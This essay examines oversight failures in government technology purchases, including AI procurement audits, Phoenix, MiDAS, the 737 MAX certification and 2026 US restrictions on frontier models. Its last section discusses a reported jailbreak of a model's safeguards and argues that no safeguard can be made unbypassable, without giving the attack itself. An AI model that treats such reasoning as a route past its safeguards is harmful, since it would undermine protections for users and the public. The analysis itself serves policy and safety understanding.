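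## Audits of government technology purchases that went wrong

Auditors can study flaws in real purchases by reading the contracts and questioning the officials responsible. In April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the whole government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed officials at the four agencies and the Department of Commerce.

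GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so its findings do not generalise to all federal AI purchases. Because it relied on documents and interviews rather than testing the systems itself, its findings are mostly officials' accounts of their own difficulties. These accounts are useful for learning how purchases go wrong, but not how often.

### Thirteen American AI purchases

Officials at all five agencies said that limited access to technical experts, such as data scientists and software engineers, made it harder to buy AI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the individual cases, because GAO started with problems that most of the agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas and then confirmed each area with all five. Officials may also find it easier to blame a shortage of specialists than their own decisions.

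Staff at Veterans Affairs struggled to set good criteria for choosing the vendor of a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims. They blamed their lack of technical expertise. Weak criteria are hard to fix later in a purchase. If they favor polished proposals, officials can score every bid conscientiously and still choose the wrong company.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which buys software that monitors networks for unusual activity, had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts. Its officials reported delays in completing their purchasing tasks. Such delays may be better than buying without specialists, since an office that waits for a specialist at least recognizes that it needs one.

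Several of the other problems had little to do with understanding machine learning. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assesses damage to buildings from aerial images, but it could not share the outputs with other federal agencies or the states because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. A competent buyer would have asked who else would need the results after a hurricane. Disaster staff could have answered, and a contract lawyer could have added a clause granting the rights to share them.

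FEMA's other purchase in the sample was a generative AI tool that helps communities write plans for reducing disaster risks. FEMA did not have time to set up a new contract before its deadline, so it used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. As a result, it could not require the vendor to carry out tests after the award, and more training would not have given officials the evidence those tests could have provided.

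GSA acquired a chatbot it had not asked for. It was buying software to track building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor offered the chatbot as an extra. GAO does not report that the chatbot worked badly, but an agency that has set no requirement for a product has nothing to test it against.

The same problem affected Maven, a much larger Defense Department programme that analyses imagery to identify potential military targets. The department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before they award further contracts.

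The White House memo on buying AI addresses many of these problems, but the 13 cases cannot show whether it works. OMB applied it to contracts solicited at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and to later renewals. GAO's sample ends in February 2025, so none of its contracts had to meet the new rules at signing. The memo also exempts AI that is part of a national security system, which probably excludes some of the military purchases.

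To address the shortage of experts, it requires each agency to convene a team from different offices. That should help an agency that has specialists in another department, but it doesn't provide specialists to an agency that has none.

### Buyers who found a problem in time

Veterans Affairs stopped one of the 13 purchases before it went into use. The SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, so that crisis staff could respond. In January 2023, officials dropped it because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. GAO does not describe how they compared the tools, so the case is better evidence that officials were willing to reject a system than that they tested it well. Still, they compared the new system with what they already had, which buyers of AI can easily forget to do.

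FEMA staff found that the damage model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors when it assessed regions unlike those in its training images. An intelligent customer should notice this kind of mismatch between test and use. The staff told the vendor but kept no record of the exchange. FEMA later extended its use of that vendor for 12 months, and in February 2026 Homeland Security reported that FEMA no longer used the system. GAO does not say why FEMA stopped using it, so it is unclear whether the staff's findings had any effect.

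Maven's officials said they took a more systematic approach, awarding fairly small contracts to several vendors and trying the products before committing to larger purchases. GSA said it was running leading models through a set of reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies. It also wanted to know whether new versions were worth their often much higher prices. Both procedures are sensible because they let a buyer compare products under the same conditions. But GAO names no product that either programme rejected as a result, so these examples don't show that the testing caught any flaws.

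In the audit's clearest refusal, the Army rejected proposals for AI to help the crew of a new combat vehicle find targets. It refused because the licence fees, at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, would have exceeded $500 million a year across the fleet. Officials can challenge a price much more easily than a claim about accuracy, because they can calculate the total cost from the proposal.

### Lessons that nobody wrote down

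Veterans Affairs had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention when it dropped SoKat. The officials responsible did not record what they had learned, so colleagues working on the same problem could not use it. GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from AI purchases, including abandoned ones. Officials at all five agencies said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

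This helps explain why, in the statistical studies of buyers, offices with more purchases in a category did not clearly get better results. Experience is of little use to an office if it leaves with the people who had it. Keeping written records is also cheaper than hiring, because an agency doesn't need a data scientist to write down that a model confused one kind of house with another.

OMB had told GSA to build an online repository by October 2025 where agencies could share knowledge, contract clauses and negotiated prices. But OMB's memo says only that agencies "should" contribute, and officials at Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA told GAO that their own policies did not require them to collect this information. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. In their replies, Homeland Security set a target date of July 31, 2026, and Veterans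 Affairs set August 1. GSA said it had a plan but gave no date, and Defense said only that it agreed.

It is unclear whether the two departments met their targets. GAO lists all four recommendations as open but gives no date for that status. It updates a recommendation only after confirming what the agency did, so an agency may have acted on a recommendation that is still listed as open.

Officials had also asked for vetted contract terms, and there has been progress on that. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model and suspend its use at any time. The vendor must report within seven days any change that makes the model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. This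 goes further than OMB's memo, which only asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features.

With a standard clause, each contracting officer doesn't have to think of these rights, but someone still has to use them. The vendor will usually be the first to judge whether a change is material, and an agency that never tests the model will have trouble disputing that judgement.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

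Phoenix, the Canadian federal government's payroll system, was ordinary software rather than AI, but the official inquiry into it shows in unusual detail what the people in charge knew. It was meant to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible, hired IBM in 2011 to customise a commercial product and launched Phoenix in two waves, in February and April 2016. A year later, about 51 percent of employees had an error in their pay, and by June 2017 the government had overpaid or underpaid its staff by a total of more than C$520 million.

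The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) called the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Three department executives ran the project and had many chances to stop it.

| When | What the executives learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2012 | IBM put the cost at C$274 million, against a budget of C$155 million | Removed or deferred more than 100 functions and cut staff and testing |
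| June 2015 | Major defects made a planned pilot in one department impossible on schedule | Cancelled the pilot |
| July 2015 | Staff at the new pay centre could handle about 150 files each, not the expected 200 | Kept assuming that they would handle 400 each with Phoenix |
| January 2016 | Departments reported data errors that could leave hundreds of people unpaid or wrongly paid | Gave no help that the auditors could find evidence of |
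| February 2016 | The consultancy Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time | Launched without considering the report |

The vendor's superior knowledge does not explain this well. IBM said at the outset that the system would cost 77 percent more than the budget, and the department responded by buying a system with fewer functions. It never asked the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that had approved the budget, for more money. The deferred functions included processing retroactive pay, such as the extra money owed to someone who has been filling in for a superior.

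The department's own testing had caught serious problems, but the executives treated the launch date as fixed. The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had planned to include. Thirty were missing at launch, and about 16 of the rest had failed their tests, which nobody ran again. At most 65 of the 111, or 59 percent, were present and had passed.

The information asymmetry that mattered most was between officials in the same department. The Deputy Minister (in Canada, the civil servant who heads a department) was formally responsible for making sure that the project had proper oversight, but knew much less than the three executives because all information about the project came through them. On February 18, 2016, six days before launch, the executives briefed the Deputy Minister on the decision to go ahead and left out important problems. In Aghion and Tirole's terms,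 the Deputy Minister had formal authority and the executives had real authority.

An outside review should have corrected this, but the executives had authority over the reviewers. The executives helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers concluded that Phoenix was ready, although their own findings included untested contingency plans and unresolved security risks. An official with no technical training could have seen this mismatch by reading the findings, but would have been misled by reading only the conclusion.

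A competent buyer would have asked how many people's pay came out the same under the old system and the new one. Gartner recommended running the two in parallel, which is normal practice when an organisation replaces payroll software. The comparison would have taken time and money, but any official could have understood the result.

Pressure to keep to the budget and timetable caused most of the damage, and the filtered briefings removed the last chance to prevent it. Ignorance also contributed. The Auditor General of Canada found that the executives did not understand the importance of the warnings, and doubted that they grasped the full extent of the problems, although they knew about many of the critical weaknesses before launch. The main remedy proposed for the approval decision was better access to information rather than training. Independent reviews would take place at each major decision,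 and their conclusions would go directly to the deputy minister.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud. When the system found a discrepancy between what a claimant and an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply in time, the system could issue a fraud finding without staff reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits. Penalties could be four times the amount in dispute, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

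The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and reversed 93 percent of them. A wider review found error rates of 85 percent among 40,195 fully automated findings and 44 percent among another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Human involvement may have helped, but staff also probably saw different kinds of cases. Even if their involvement explains the whole difference, almost half of the accusations they helped make were still wrong.

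State officials chose to let the system decide cases alone. It is less clear what the vendors told them before launch, or whether anyone warned them. The officials needed to ask how many of the people the system accused had committed fraud. At an error rate of 85 percent, a caseworker who checked 20 findings at random would expect about 17 to be wrong. The chance of finding no errors among five would be less than one in 10,000. This check requires experience with unemployment claims but no knowledge of software.

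Ignorance of that basic figure is therefore a better explanation than ignorance of the technology. Some of the damage came from a rule that counted silence as evidence of guilt, which an official could have read in plain English. The state also collected the penalties, so a wrong accusation could bring in money until somebody challenged it, and this gave the agency less reason to look for errors.

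The courts provided oversight that the agency had not. Claimants sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. In 2019 a federal appeals court denied agency officials immunity from a claim that they had deprived people of a fair process. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to settle for $20 million. The case gives some support for using liability in place of expert approval, but the settlement came about seven years after the agency had stopped making the automated findings.

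### The Los Angeles school chatbot

The Los Angeles school district bought a chatbot called "Ed" from a small company, AllHere, to give students and parents personal advice and information. The school board approved a contract worth up to $6 million over five years, and the district launched Ed in March 2024. Within about three months, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff because of its finances, and the district switched the chatbot off after paying about $3 million.

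In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that the company had claimed revenue of about $3.7 million for 2020 when the real figure was about $11,000, and that it had misrepresented who its customers were. The allegations concern statements to investors rather than to the district. If they are true, investors with their own money at stake also failed to discover the company's condition.

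A competent buyer would have asked for audited accounts, called the company's other large customers, and asked what would happen to the service and to students' data if the company failed. These are routine checks for any small supplier. A machine-learning expert who examined only the chatbot might have found it impressive and still missed the main risk.

A former senior engineer at AllHere said publicly that the chatbot shared students' personal information with outside companies that did not need it, and that he had raised the problem before the company collapsed. The district's inspector general opened an investigation. It is not established how far warnings reached the officials who could have acted on them, so this case is much weaker evidence than Phoenix about what the buyers knew. It is reasonably good evidence that they depended on a supplier whose finances could not support the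 contract.

### What a file of failures leaves out

Auditors usually investigate a project like Phoenix because it has failed. This makes it easy to overestimate how much the buyers' ignorance mattered. Suppose that agencies make 1,000 purchases, 900 of them without technical staff, and that 10 percent fail whether or not technical staff are involved. Auditors who study all 100 failures will find that 90 involved no technical staff. Ignorance would seem to have caused nearly all of them, though in this example expertise makes no difference.

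If technical staff instead halved the failure rate, to 5 percent, the auditors would find 95 failures, 90 of them in purchases made without technical staff. That share rises only from 90 to about 95 percent, so the failures look almost the same whether expertise has no effect or halves the failure rate. The auditors would also need to know how many purchases succeeded with and without experts. The statistical studies of government buyers include purchases that went well, so they are a better guide to the size of the effect, even though they cover few AI systems.

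Hindsight creates a similar problem with warnings, because an auditor who knows how a project ended can pick out the ones that proved right. The table of missed chances for Phoenix is damning, but large software projects that end well probably also produce worrying checklists and pessimistic advice from consultants. Launching a payroll system after cancelling its pilot because of major defects was still unreasonable, but an ignored warning isn't always a sign of incompetence.

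Failures that nobody notices never reach an auditor. People whose pay is wrong complain at once, but many of the people MiDAS accused did not know until the state began to take their money. A model that ranks some applicants too low could escape attention for longer. Agencies with the least expertise may be the least likely to discover such errors, so their record could look better than it is. An audit office could avoid much of this bias by choosing AI purchases at random when agencies sign the contracts, then testing the systems two years later, whether or not anyone had complained.

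## The Boeing 737 MAX inquiries

The crashes of two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX in March 2017 through delegated approval, in which the regulated company or its employees carry out part of the regulator's review. Like the audits of failed purchases, investigations of this case cannot show how often delegation fails, but the investigators obtained records from both Boeing and the FAA that show in unusual detail who at the FAA knew what.

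Most of the evidence comes from three inquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of staff from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, produced *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Republicans called that report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published a timeline of the certification in 2020 and an audit in 2021.

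### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle of the oncoming air.

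Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable handling near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing approved a stronger version. At low speeds, this version could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, four times the original limit, according to a Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter (SCSC, 2021).

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would have moved just over 1 degree by then, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. After nine seconds, the stabilizer would have moved about 2.4 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it, and it did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

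Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too short a time for pilots to respond. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee acknowledges that Boeing had no obligation to share this with the FAA.

### How the FAA handed over the review

US law lets the FAA authorise private individuals to inspect and test aircraft on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these people itself, and they dealt directly with an FAA contact. Under a programme that the FAA created in 2005 and fully introduced by 2009, experienced manufacturers appoint and manage them. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these representatives.

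The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones. In late 2013 it kept 59 of the MAX's 87 certification plans and delegated the rest. By November 2016 it had kept only 12 of 91, and by March 2017 it had kept none, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The FAA also handed over safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept. It still had formal authority over MCAS because it issued the certificate, but Boeing had most of the real authority.

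The FAA engineer who reviewed the MCAS safety assessment recommended delegating it without knowing that Boeing had made the system stronger. The engineer had technical training, but Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the change. An official who signs approvals and decides which files go to a specialist takes a similar risk.

A shortage of staff probably encouraged delegation. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that shortages "may have contributed" to the small number of FAA specialists on the MAX, while the House committee treated the shortage as an established cause. The 1,500 representatives did work that the FAA would otherwise have had to do, so their ratio to the 24 engineers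 does not by itself show whether oversight was adequate. That depended on whether the engineers could check enough of the representatives' work while also reviewing whatever the FAA had kept.

### What people at the FAA knew

Some FAA staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but they were not the ones deciding whether it was safe or what pilots should learn about it.

| When | What happened | What FAA staff knew |
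|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Early briefings gave few details |
| March 2016 | Boeing approved the stronger version | The official who agreed, hours later, to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know |
| Summer 2016 | FAA pilots test-flew the MAX | The test pilots knew, but key certification engineers did not |
| January 2019 | The FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS | Several certification engineers saw the full picture for the first time |

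In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might mean a "greater certification and training impact". Their alternative, describing it as part of the speed trim system, was not false. The Technical Advisory Board (2020), which reported to the FAA on the later redesign, described it the same way. A reviewer would have had to ask how MCAS differed from the rest of that system to discover the problem.

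Boeing's paperwork made MCAS harder for the FAA to assess. Boeing revised many of the documents from those for the previous 737 and spread the description of MCAS across several files. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA engineers could not have learned from these documents which inputs MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA received hazard information only in summary, and too late to influence the design.

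Boeing also kept some important analyses to itself. One found that the failure of an angle sensor could be catastrophic but was extremely unlikely. A revised hazard assessment in 2016 concluded that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react could not regain control.

### Whether the FAA lacked expertise

The four-second assumption is good evidence that the FAA lacked expertise, because it matched the FAA's own guidance for test flights, which allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies that supported the guidance, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The FAA had very few certification staff who specialised in human factors, the study of how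 people interact with machines. With more of these specialists, the FAA might have challenged the assumption without any secret information from Boeing.

Missing information explains the rest of the failure better than missing skill does. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA concluded in a January 2019 analysis that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. This conclusion suited the FAA, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, made up of people who certify aircraft, reached a similar one. With the benefit of hindsight, it judged that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have asked for further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control that pilots use to raise the nose.

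Some reviewers noticed the danger. In 2015 a Boeing representative acting for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. These representatives had contributory expertise but were not independent of Boeing. Under Boeing's procedures, they had to try to solve problems internally before involving FAA engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported perceiving "undue pressure".

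The House committee also reports that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request. It blames the crashes partly on regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. But the example of overruling it names involves lightning protection on the Boeing 787, so it is evidence about the FAA in general rather than about MCAS.

A draft FAA staff survey gives the committee's view some support. In the certification service, 56 percent of respondents believed that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited across the wider safety organisation replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. Some respondents complained that the FAA chose managers without regard to technical skill, and that these managers did not understand the risks of their decisions. The survey therefore suggests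 that the people who signed lacked expertise, as well as that the specialists lacked power.

The FAA had better information after the Lion Air crash but did not ground the aircraft. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated the risk at about 15 accidents over the fleet's full service life, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA had ordered new instructions for pilots in November, and it let the MAX keep flying until three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. HSToday reports that the Inspector General later found the FAA's response was consistent with its overall process for assessing risk after an accident. The process itself may therefore have tolerated too much risk.

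### The safety record before the crashes

The safety record under delegation had been excellent. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head pointed to one fatality in ten years and 90 million flights. Most aviation regulators delegate some of their work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator supervises it properly.

But counting flights is a poor way to judge how well a regulator approves new designs. Many aircraft flying in those years had passed certification before manufacturers began appointing their own representatives under the new programme. Those 90 million flights also involved far fewer design approvals. Boeing developed both the 787 and the 737 MAX under the programme, and regulators grounded both, the 787 after battery fires. The groundings show that the flight record was weaker evidence for the programme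 than it seemed, although two aircraft are too few to condemn delegation and not all of their problems came from it.

### The 2020 law and later reviews

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law addresses access to information and independence as well as expertise. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. Before delegating the review of a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will respond to it. The law also authorised money to recruit and retain technical specialists.

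The FAA's independence was still in doubt when the MAX returned for approval. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. By then everyone involved knew that MCAS was dangerous and that reaction time mattered.

In its 2021 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing's representatives were still not independent enough. FAA engineers also struggled to do their own certification work while supervising Boeing's. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations, and two were still open in June 2026. One covers the rule for new versions of existing aircraft, which limits the review to the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. Boeing had not changed the angle sensor, so a review under this rule could miss the danger of connecting it to MCAS. The other calls for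 better procedures in the FAA group that evaluates how crews will operate an aircraft.

The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that weak processes limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing, and that the agency still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure. The office made 16 more recommendations. Completing a recommendation changes a procedure but may not help the agency's engineers catch more flaws. The FAA could measure whether it does by having its engineers repeat a random sample of the reviews it delegates and count the serious problems that Boeing's representatives missed.

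### What applies to AI systems

Officials who approve AI systems also depend on developers to tell them what has changed. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. The new GSA contract clause on material changes has a similar weakness. An agency could reduce this risk by asking for a list of all changes and rerunning its own tests after each update.

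Many AI systems rely on a person to catch mistakes, as the MAX relied on its pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that the response of a test pilot who knows which fault is coming is poor evidence of how an airline pilot would respond on a routine flight. Likewise, a vendor's staff may catch errors in a demonstration that a busy caseworker would miss. Without any knowledge of machine learning, an approver can ask how often ordinary staff catch errors during normal work. The approver can also follow the panel's advice to the FAA and refuse to accept a function's description if it is spread across several documents.

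Boeing classified one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability had to be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing's calculation included a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system itself could fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the requirement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not the industry's standard method. Reviewers of AI systems such as language models usually have no agreed maximum failure rate and no standard method for calculating a system's failure rate.

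The lack of standards makes delegation riskier for AI. A Boeing representative who disagreed with a manager could at least point to a written rule, whereas an employee in the same role at an AI company might have only their own judgement. A private auditor paid by the developer would have a similar problem.

Aviation regulators also know many of the ways aircraft fail, and an airliner crash prompts a detailed investigation. The sensor failure was foreseeable, and investigators could compare two similar accidents. An AI system may fail in ways that nobody thought to test, and its failures can go unnoticed.

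But many AI systems are much easier to test than an aircraft. A benefits agency with access to a fraud model can run it on thousands of old claims whose outcomes the agency knows, at little cost and without putting anyone in danger.

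## US government decisions on frontier models in 2026

Officials who test a frontier model have no past cases with known outcomes to check it against, and millions of people use the model for different purposes. Within two weeks in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6.

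The evidence on these decisions is thinner than for the 737 MAX. Most of it comes from the companies and from people who spoke to journalists anonymously, so a lot of it is one side's account.

### The order against Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released both on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend software.

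Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

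Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so officials had reason to take its warning more seriously than they would a rival's.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order on June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

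The administration and Anthropic disagree about most of what happened that day. The administration's version comes from unnamed officials and from posts by David Sacks, a White House adviser, summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's version comes from a source close to the company and from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

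| Disputed point | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours asking the company to withdraw the model | The first call came at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline |
| Evidence | Amazon's findings were proof of a national security risk | Officials gave only verbal evidence, and the letter had no specifics |
| Severity | The jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
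| Response | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The order was a misunderstanding |

Both accounts of the warning may be partly true. Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so even by its own timing the two sides had more than four hours to talk. But the 90-minute deadline to fix the flaw left the company little choice in practice but to withdraw the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks risky requests, only during the two and a half weeks of talks that followed.

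Officials also accused Anthropic of recklessness. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. Officials were right not to accept Amodei's assurances without evidence, since Anthropic earned money while the model stayed online. But they could have checked his main assurance, that other models could do the same thing, by giving those models the same task.

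### How much a small flaw reveals

Amazon's report showed that a safeguard had failed. An official also needed to know whether the failure gave attackers anything they could not already get. The website We Got This Covered, summarising a Politico article, reported that a senior White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. If so, the government had checked that the jailbreak worked, but it is unclear whether anyone in government compared Fable 5 with other models before the order.

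Anthropic made that comparison and found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and at least eight other models could do that too. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat the test.

Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity company, read the report and concluded that it described work defenders need to do. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer and given her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, though it is unclear how many had seen Amazon's findings.

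Officials could reasonably reply that a minor flaw in the safeguards may be a sign of a more serious one. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Amazon got past one of them within two days of the launch. A foreign intelligence service might get further. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lawyers at Mayer Brown, who question other parts of the order, write in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported abilities give this fear a factual basis.

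How much the jailbreak should have changed an official's mind depends on how often researchers find small flaws in strong safeguards. Suppose an official initially sees a 20 percent chance that Fable 5's safeguards are weak, and that researchers would find a small flaw in weak safeguards 90 percent of the time. The discovery should raise the official's estimate to only 22 percent if researchers would also find such a flaw in strong safeguards 80 percent of the time, but to 69 percent if they would do so 10 percent of the time.

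AI security specialists would know that the first case is closer to the truth. Anthropic said at launch that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be more informative than a narrow one. Anthropic says testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours in total on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

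The flaw may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the order. If officials mainly distrusted Anthropic's choice of customers, proof that the flaw was minor would not have reassured them.

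Others suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Journalists' sources cannot settle how much each reason mattered, so the case is only moderate evidence that officials misunderstood the technology.

### A safeguard that nobody could ever bypass

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted Anthropic create safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Sacks described a narrower demand, that Anthropic fix the jailbreak Amazon had found or withdraw the model. Whether officials asked for a guarantee against every future jailbreak is therefore unconfirmed.

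No developer could honestly give that guarantee. People can phrase a request to a language model in practically unlimited ways, so testers can try only a tiny share of them, and finding no jailbreak does not prove that none exists. Even if a safeguard stopped all but one in a million attempts, and each attempt were independent, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one success in three million attempts.

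The same request can come from an attacker or from someone protecting a company's software. A stricter filter blocks more attackers but also more defenders, and only a filter that refused everything would stop every harmful request. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and many users complained.

Anthropic benefits from a lower standard, but independent specialists agree with it on this point. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Andrew Reddie (2026), who directs a security research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that a model nobody can jailbreak is unattainable, at least as of June 2026, and that rules which assume perfect control may be incompatible with useful frontier models. The alternative is to combine several imperfect defences, such as filters, monitoring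 and checks on users, to make misuse difficult and expensive.

If officials did demand perfection, their lack of technical knowledge led to automatic refusal rather than automatic approval. A reviewer who applies that standard refuses every model, so a refusal is no more informative about a particular model than automatic approval would be. Developers would also have less reason to improve their safeguards, because no improvement would be enough.

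### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. More than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, could use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners. He also reserved the right to change the list of institutions at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

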